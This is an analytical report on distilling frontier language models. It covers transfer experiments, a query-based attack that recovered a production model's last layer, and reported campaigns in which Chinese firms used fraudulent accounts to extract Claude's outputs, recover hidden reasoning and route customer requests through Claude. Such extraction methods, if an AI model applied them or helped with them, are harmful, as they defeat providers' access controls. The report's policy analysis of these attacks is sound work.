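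### Why rivals want the hidden reasoning

A finished answer may leave out how the model found the solution. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that reasoning traces can contain information missing from the answer, which makes them especially valuable as training data. Traces are also much longer than answers. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, the reasoning of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged about 6,100 tokens per question. Under L_text, the student learns from predicting each of those tokens, and each is a small step from the one before, while a student that sees only the answer has to learn a much larger jump from question to answer.

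Zhang and colleagues found that training on answers alone left one student model worse at competition mathematics than before any distillation.

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers still get the answers and often a summary of the reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the summaries from GPT-5.4 mini were about a quarter as long as the full reasoning and tended to be vague. For a problem about vectors, one summary described plans to set up a proportional relationship and solve the resulting equations, but included neither step. Student models trained directly on the summaries and answers did very badly, perhaps because they learned to announce steps without carrying them out.

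However, a rival can use the same material to produce new reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used examples from models with visible reasoning to train a separate model, which then wrote out detailed reasoning leading from a question to the teacher's answer. Student models learned far more from this invented reasoning than from the answers and summaries, and it doesn't have to match the teacher's actual reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026), which works with answers from Claude Fable 5 and a GPT-6.1 model, explicitly aims to produce reasoning that suits the student's own model family rather than recover the teacher's wording.

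In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, students even learned better from the invented reasoning than from R1's real reasoning, apparently because the invented version left out the dead ends. That casts some doubt on the value of the original reasoning. But they also found that when R1 supplied the examples, students could do about as well by training directly on R1's reasoning. R1 was roughly as good as GPT-5.4 mini, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a rival could recover from a teacher well ahead of every open model. OpenAI tested the value of the original reasoning more directly and found that students given the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students given summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

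Hiding a model's reasoning probably conceals less when the model works as an agent. OpenAI lists tool interactions among what users can normally see. If a model repairs a program by running it, reading the error, editing a file and running it again, those steps show the customer much of its method.

### What outputs can't reveal

Distillation does not give the rival the teacher's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) have come closest to extracting a commercial language model's weights through queries, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

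The method worked because that layer takes the numbers the rest of the model has computed, perhaps a few thousand, and turns them into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. Suppose the model with four words had only two such numbers. Every list of four scores it produced would then be a mixture of the same two lists in different proportions. Someone who collected enough lists of scores could detect this pattern and use it to work out how many numbers the layer takes in, along with an equivalent version of the layer.

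Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores, so they reconstructed the scores using two features that some APIs offered. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the layers before it are not linear. In a model with the dimensions of Kimi K3, the last layer would hold about 1.2 billion weights, or around 0.04% of the total.

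Collected outputs also contain little information about how the model responds to prompts that nobody sent. If a model behaves unusually on one prompt in a million, a random collection of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A secret passphrase, like the one Banerjee suggests developers could train into a model to identify stolen copies, would be even harder to find by chance. A student would almost certainly not learn the response to the passphrase, which a stolen copy would include. The same goes for useful abilities that the rival never thought to ask about, and for anything that the teacher refuses to do.

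A student can still learn more than its training data contains, as the experiment with the missing 3s showed. OpenAI warns that a student trained on harmless programming and defensive security work may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. So a rival doesn't need to prompt for every ability separately, but it can't know which ones the student has learned until it tests for them.

Rivals cannot directly distil a model that its developer keeps internal, because they cannot query it. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had not publicly named, played a key part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Outsiders learned of that model through the incident. If a developer uses an internal model to train one that it sells, a rival that distils the public model may indirectly copy some of the internal model's ability.

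## Experiments on how much capability outputs transfer

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an internal study of how cyber skills pass from one model to another. The company trained two student models, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool interactions that customers normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning.

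After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on visible outputs. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student trained on the exact reasoning stayed ahead only when both could use the highest amount of computing tested while answering. At lower amounts, the student trained on visible outputs did better.

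Length may explain the reversal. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) note in *Compress-Distill* that training on long reasoning traces encourages students to write long reasoning themselves, and a tight limit on output length can stop such a student before it reaches an answer. They collected about 283,000 correct solutions from each of two large open-weight teachers and had other models shorten the reasoning to between 8.6% and 21% of its original length before training students on it.

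OpenAI takes its results as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of offensive skills. That seems right for a rival that can let its student model think at length, as a large AI company can. But OpenAI used the student trained on visible outputs as its baseline, so the comparison measures only what the hidden reasoning adds. It doesn't measure how much of the teacher's ability the visible outputs already carry, which matters more for comparing distillation with theft.

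### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, separates the effects of distillation on a student model from those of reinforcement learning. It reports that reinforcement learning does more to improve the model's success on a single attempt, while distillation is a more efficient way to widen its "reasoning boundary", the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

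*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be a longer version of the same work, describes the experiments. The researchers trained small open-weight models on the same mathematics problems in three ways: distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning. For most students, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

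Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every model except a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Doing both, in that order, gave the highest accuracy.

The measure behind the finding about range is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

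Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. In these experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large.

This is because imitation is "mode-covering" and reinforcement learning tends to be "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, such as a method that a model often uses. Suppose a teacher solves one kind of problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half. Both methods always work, and guessing always fails. The teacher has two small students, and neither can match it exactly.

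| Method | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Geometry | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The imitation loss heavily penalises a student that almost never does something the teacher often does. It is 0.92 for the broad student and 2.31 for the narrow one, so imitation favours the broad student, even though that student guesses a fifth of the time. Reinforcement learning counts only correct answers, so it favours the narrow student, which is right 99% of the time, compared with 80% for the broad one.

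Now suppose both students meet a harder problem that only geometry can solve, and choose their methods with the same probabilities as before. In ten attempts, the broad student has a 99% chance of solving it at least once, and the narrow student has about a 10% chance. The broad student gives further reinforcement learning more successes to reward, so a student can look unimpressive right after distillation and still be a good starting point for further training.

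After reinforcement learning, the students scored about the same on the harder mathematics problems whether they had learned from full reasoning or from rough reconstructions of it. In OpenAI's study, the advantage of the exact reasoning also shrank, but it remained at the largest budget. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run the combined training only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They tested only mathematics, though they expect the same pattern for long programming tasks.

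### Copying style and copying reasoning

Earlier experiments had made distillation look much weaker. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these student models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But in targeted tests, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily. They learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without becoming more accurate, and the raters often missed their errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting from a better base model would help more than adding imitation data.

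Less than two years later, DeepSeek got a very different result. In January 2025 it released R1, along with smaller models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. As Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out, DeepSeek used plain fine-tuning on R1's text, so the training method was much the same as in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1's scores with those of four Qwen student models on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

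| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student in the table has nearly as many active parameters as its teacher, R1. But R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the 32B student. The student therefore needs about a twenty-first of the memory, and it scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME and 87% as high on GPQA. The smallest student did much worse. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

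These results differ from those of 2023 mainly for two reasons. The first is the base model. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the largest that Gudibande and colleagues used, on about one trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, the basis of DeepSeek's Qwen students, on up to 18 trillion. The later students had already learned far more mathematics before DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs. DeepSeek built its two smallest Qwen students on versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which helps explain why the 1.5B student did so much better on MATH than on science questions.

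The other difference is the data. The 2023 students were trained mostly on finished answers to everyday requests, whereas R1's data contained long reasoning for problems with checkable answers. There was also far more of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, around 27 times the largest amount in the 2023 study. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) tested which parts of such examples students learn from. Leaving the question, the final answer or both out of the training loss gave almost as good results as training on the full example, as long as the loss still covered the reasoning.

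The kind of ability probably matters too. A student that doesn't know a fact can't work it out from the tone of other answers. But a method such as checking each line of a calculation applies to thousands of problems, so a student can learn it from examples and use it on new problems.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, and its result differs from that of Javaheri and colleagues, but the two used very different teachers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 47% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after distillation from R1. R1 was far larger than its students and had been through expensive training. In most of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model trained in the same modest way as the students it was compared with. A student has more to gain from a teacher that is far ahead of anything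 the rival could train alone, which is the case that matters for frontier models.

### How much computing distillation saves

Researchers can also measure transfer by how much computing a rival saves. If an ordinary model needs five times as much computing as a distilled one to reach the same score, distillation makes training five times as efficient. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing could then match what the leader would achieve with half of the leader's computing.

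Epoch AI estimated this gain for the students distilled from R1. On GPQA, they matched models that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude, or at least a factor of 100. Epoch AI distrusts these estimates because they differ so widely between the two tests, so it looked for evidence from models that do well on a wider range of tests.

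Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Epoch AI's other example is OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones. Judging by their speed, they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. But researchers were misled by human preference ratings in 2023, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

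Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing severalfold without closing it. CNAS cites this work as evidence that distillation is worthwhile, but calls the measurements limited. They also measure somewhat different savings, since Olmo 3 needed less training text and the mini models needed fewer parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), a study by the server maker Lenovo, also found that distilled models performed better for the computing used, but it focused on small models for customers with limited hardware.

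### Skills outside the training data

A rival would like training on one skill to improve others too. OpenAI's study partly tested this, because the training tasks were programming and defensive security, while the concern was attacks. However, these skills overlap heavily, since finding a flaw to fix it involves most of the work of finding one to exploit.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's political censorship when trained on unrelated tasks. They work for CTGT, a company that sells customised models. Their teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive subjects. Its censorship score was about 45 points higher on 76 questions about sensitive Chinese topics than on matched questions about other topics. The researchers then trained an American open-weight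 model on the teacher's outputs for financial reasoning. The student became better at finance, but its censorship stayed at the level of the original American model.

This result is reassuring for people who worry about hidden political bias, but it also suggests that a rival may not be able to copy a whole model by asking about one subject. It covers only one trait of one teacher model, though, and a habit of avoiding certain topics may transfer less easily than a reasoning skill.

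As a control in the same study, Yu and colleagues also trained the student on its own outputs, and it reached the same score in finance as it did with the more advanced teacher. Some of the improvement that people credit to a teacher may therefore come from practising on suitable examples, whoever wrote them. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate this effect from the teacher's contribution. To measure that contribution, a researcher has to compare the teacher's student with one that had the same amount of training without that teacher.

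Good benchmark scores can also exaggerate how broad the transfer was. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, making them perform less well in general. A rival that chooses its prompts to resemble a well-known test will improve most on that test, and outsiders who see only the score can't tell how far the improvement extends.

### A ceiling or only a lag

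One way to test whether distillation has a ceiling or only a lag is to keep the teacher fixed and improve the student. If there is a ceiling, the student will stop short of its teacher however much data and training the rival adds. If there is only a lag, the student will eventually reach the teacher's level, but by then the leader will probably have a better model.

The students distilled from R1 come close to such an experiment. On AIME, the smallest student trailed R1 by 50.9 percentage points and the largest by 7.2, so the limit on what R1's outputs can transfer depends heavily on the student. The largest student was still 9.4 points behind on GPQA, but DeepSeek had not trained these students with reinforcement learning, and experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that doing so would have improved them.

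Small students seem limited in how much they can learn from a large teacher. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) notes that they often struggle to absorb a large teacher's reasoning unless it is adapted for them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. A student that much smaller than Kimi K3 would have 28 billion parameters. A rival could avoid this limit by training a student about as large as the teacher, but it would first need the chips and data to pretrain that student.

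If the student model is large enough, most of the remaining difficulty is in the work after distillation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert thinks that fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. He says the developer must then generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before its model can compete with the best open ones. Epoch AI agrees that a rival will probably need its own reinforcement learning and the practice environments for it. The teacher's ability sets no obvious limit on that later training.

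The evidence that a student can surpass a much stronger teacher is weaker, because the teachers in *Learning beyond Teacher* were no larger than their student.

The argument that weights matter more is that a copy distilled from outputs comes later and is weaker than the original. The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for the weakness. Lambert, for example, judges from the timing that Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

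Distillation can also keep a team from judging its own pre-training, according to Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Zhu's explanation on 3 December 2026 of why the company avoids distillation. Zhu called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, Zhu said, the model improves so quickly that the team can no longer tell whether its pre-training was any good. The team then fails to develop its own method. Zhu also expects distillation to lose value as models do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text.

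ByteDance has a reason to present its choice as far-sighted, since Zhu admits that it is still clearly behind the leading American companies, but the argument is plausible. It implies that a rival could match released models for years without learning how to build a better one. Benchmarks would show only a lag, and the rival's inability to surpass those models would become visible only if it lost access to its teacher models or tried to take the lead.

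### Why there is no public experiment at frontier scale

Javaheri and colleagues tested the combined training only on students of up to 3 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many. The largest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 had 70 billion. CNAS estimates that frontier-scale training runs with and without distilled data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and cites an Epoch AI projection that the cost will exceed $1 billion by 2027. Few universities or public institutes could pay for such runs.

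Researchers face obstacles besides money. Javaheri and colleagues chose not to distil the most capable closed models partly because of safety concerns. A company that distilled a competitor's model without permission would create evidence against itself by publishing the results. Frontier developers could run the comparison most easily, because they have the chips and teacher models and routinely distil their own models. But a detailed account of what worked would also show their rivals how to do it.

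Comparing finished models can't replace experiments because it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but the pattern could also arise if Chinese developers spent their limited computing on the skills that customers pay for.

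Even a successful experiment might soon be out of date because, as CNAS notes, rivals' methods keep changing. CNAS also expects the effect of using a teacher model as a grader to differ substantially between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million. Most published experiments use short problems with answers that a program can check, while an AI researcher's work consists largely of long tasks without such answers.

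## What the known distillation campaigns took, and what came of them

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns show what well-equipped companies thought was worth taking, but they can't replace the missing experiment at frontier scale because outsiders can't see how the companies used the answers.

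MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and mostly wanted examples of Claude programming and using tools as an agent. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, had more than 3.4 million exchanges, which covered programming, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

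DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, but used them in more varied ways. It had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, which provided rewards for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, much as Zhang and colleagues did with a model they had trained for the purpose. And it collected inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

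Anthropic next attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters, 2026). The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 640,000 a day. The operators targeted agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

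Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

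The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added together.

By this time the companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Claude normally shows only in summary. These companies may have got more from Claude than an ordinary customer could, judging by OpenAI's experiment with exact reasoning.

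Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real requests make good training prompts because they show what customers need. The practice also means that someone who tested a Chinese model through its developer's API, rather than by running downloaded weights, might sometimes have been testing Claude.

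### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation so far. They named six companies, adding StepFun to Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The material they list goes well beyond programming and includes legal work, creative writing and question answering that DeepSeek allegedly collected. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own engineering.

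The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale measures how much effort a company put into distillation, and a large effort can still contribute only a modest share of the company's results.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was groundless in fact and law and that distillation is a neutral technique developers everywhere use, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. It also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies' own research reports disclose that they have extensively distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted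 against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry asked the United States to stop "smearing China", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

The counter-accusation has some basis. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model that learned partly from Kimi. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and Inkling's developer could legally learn from them, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. The ministry considers such geographic restrictions unfair. This dispute over permission has no bearing on how much a student model learns. If anything, the ministry's defence of distillation as a way to make models learn more efficiently supports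 the view that it works.

### How much text is in 16 million exchanges

Anthropic counted exchanges, but what matters for training is how much useful text they contained. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a rough estimate in Interconnects by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He counted only Moonshot and MiniMax, which together had about 16.4 million exchanges:

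16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is 23 to 63 times the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by CNAS.

CNAS argues that even after dividing the tokens among the three companies, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. Using Anthropic's actual split gives a different result.

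| Company | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |

DeepSeek's share in February was smaller than R1's own dataset. Lambert thought it would have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. R1's fine-tuning examples averaged about 8,000 tokens, so 10,000 is plausible for a long piece of reasoning but less plausible for one step of an agent's work. An agent resends the conversation so far with each request, so the same text can be counted many times. If a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 new tokens, the exchanges carry 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 20,000. They total 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 per exchange, which is within Lambert's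 range, but the finished transcript contains only 20,000 tokens.

If every exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected about 16 billion tokens. That is a tenth of Lambert's lower figure, but two and a half times as much as R1's fine-tuning data.

The estimate also counts every exchange as training text, but some exchanges produce only a grade, and others clean up text the company already has. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean material it had already distilled. A company would also discard wrong answers and duplicates.

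Even so, the campaigns probably yielded enough text to matter in post-training. The Allen Institute used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Lambert, who worked on the model, considers ten times that amount very reasonable. Pre-training uses far more text, and 400 billion tokens would be only about 2% of what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

Lambert concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in these companies' post-training. That argument rested partly on DeepSeek's low number of exchanges, and later disclosures weaken that part. DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported for it in February. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to make a difference even in pre-training.

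### How far to trust the accusations

All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter limits on their access to chips. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web version of an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic says it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. That is fairly specific evidence of who made the requests, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

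The counts could be too low or too high. Anthropic can only count the campaigns it detects, and it can't see what the same companies took from OpenAI or Google. But the resellers that Chinese companies used also carried traffic from unrelated customers, and Anthropic may have attributed some of that traffic to the companies.

A more obvious problem with the agencies' advisory is that some of its dates don't fit. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Ten have identifiable release dates.

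| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3, first version** | December 2024 |
| **DeepSeek R1, first version** | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two names on the list, GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano, don't exactly match anything OpenAI released.

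So eight of the twelve came out after the first versions of both DeepSeek models and can't have helped to train them. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 by December. But Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after even the updated R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the campaign had supposedly ended. The list could be an accurate record of what DeepSeek collected over a longer period, and the agencies could have got the dates and student models wrong.

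This matters because R1 convinced many people that China had nearly caught up. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the agencies' list that were clearly available in time, and R1 could not have reached its level of reasoning by training on their outputs. In DeepSeek's own tests, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME, while R1 scored 79.8%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a better candidate. It came out in September 2024, and OpenAI did accuse DeepSeek of taking its hidden reasoning, but o1 is not on the agencies' list. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models for R1, but the advisory isn't good evidence that distillation explains R1's performance.

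It is also uncertain how much data from Claude Fable 5 Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. The agencies say it used a significant amount, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation in July. But Anthropic's September report is mostly about Claude Opus, another family of models. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its forwarded requests to Opus, and the report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Lambert's view that Fable came out too late to have influenced K3 fits better with Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have unpublished evidence.

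The blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time. Training on Claude's answers could cause that, but so could training on web pages that contain them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that developers put into a model's output, would be stronger evidence, but they would show only that the Chinese developers had used text from American models. A student model could pick up the pattern without becoming much more capable.

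The source of such text is also getting harder to identify. In a later post, Lambert points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. If one Chinese company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, another can distil that model without sending Anthropic a request.

### How the gap has changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. SCSP used a chart of the index to estimate the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and added a later comparison of two models.

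| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| Later comparison: Claude Fable 5 (163), Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

The timing suggests that the known campaigns were not the main cause of China's progress, because the gap did not narrow most while they were under way. It fell by about 23 points before February 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. It then tripled during 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models. It narrowed again in 2026, when the recorded traffic was heaviest.

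The comparison is crude. Chinese developers could have used GPT outputs in 2023 and 2024 without anyone recording it, and the gap changes abruptly whenever either side releases a model. The gap might also have grown by more than 6 points in 2025 without distillation. But it is hard to attribute the early narrowing to the campaigns, because they had barely begun by then.

Comparing the companies gives another rough test of whether the number of exchanges largely determines a model's quality. Between May and July 2026, Alibaba had more than six times as many recorded exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot's K3 was the model that came within 5 points of Fable 5. Part of the explanation may be that Alibaba was still turning its data into models when K3 appeared in mid-July.

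Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the current lag at about six and a half months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that the lag for open-weight models has been shorter since January 2026, averaging four months, or 8 index points.

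These figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A forward-looking measure would be how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1, and the follower is 10 points behind. The leader was at the follower's level five months ago, but the follower needs ten months to reach the leader's current level. If American companies blocked distillation tomorrow, the backward-looking lag would be the same the next day, even if the forward-looking lag had doubled.

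### Why the narrow gap doesn't prove that distillation caused it

The most direct attempt to isolate the effect of distillation starts from computing power. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and reports an estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. The actual lag is about half that. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps as much as having four times as many chips.

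The numbers are consistent if the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio in computing power. A fourfold boost would then reduce the ratio from 16 to 4, which halves its logarithm and so halves the lag from 13 months to six and a half. A fourfold boost also fits Epoch AI's weak guess of a severalfold saving in computing.

But the result depends heavily on the starting ratio. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. Under the same logarithmic rule, that ratio would put China only about eight months behind without any distillation, leaving little more than a month to explain. The two ratios come from different dates and may not count the same chips, so neither calculation settles how much distillation helped.

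Chinese companies' chips are especially hard to count because so many of them are abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it. ByteDance uses a cluster of NVIDIA's best chips in Norway, and other companies have bought smuggled chips or gaming cards that fall just below the export limits. If a count misses some of this computing power, China's models look more surprising than they are, and an estimate that attributes to distillation whatever the counted chips can't explain will be too high.

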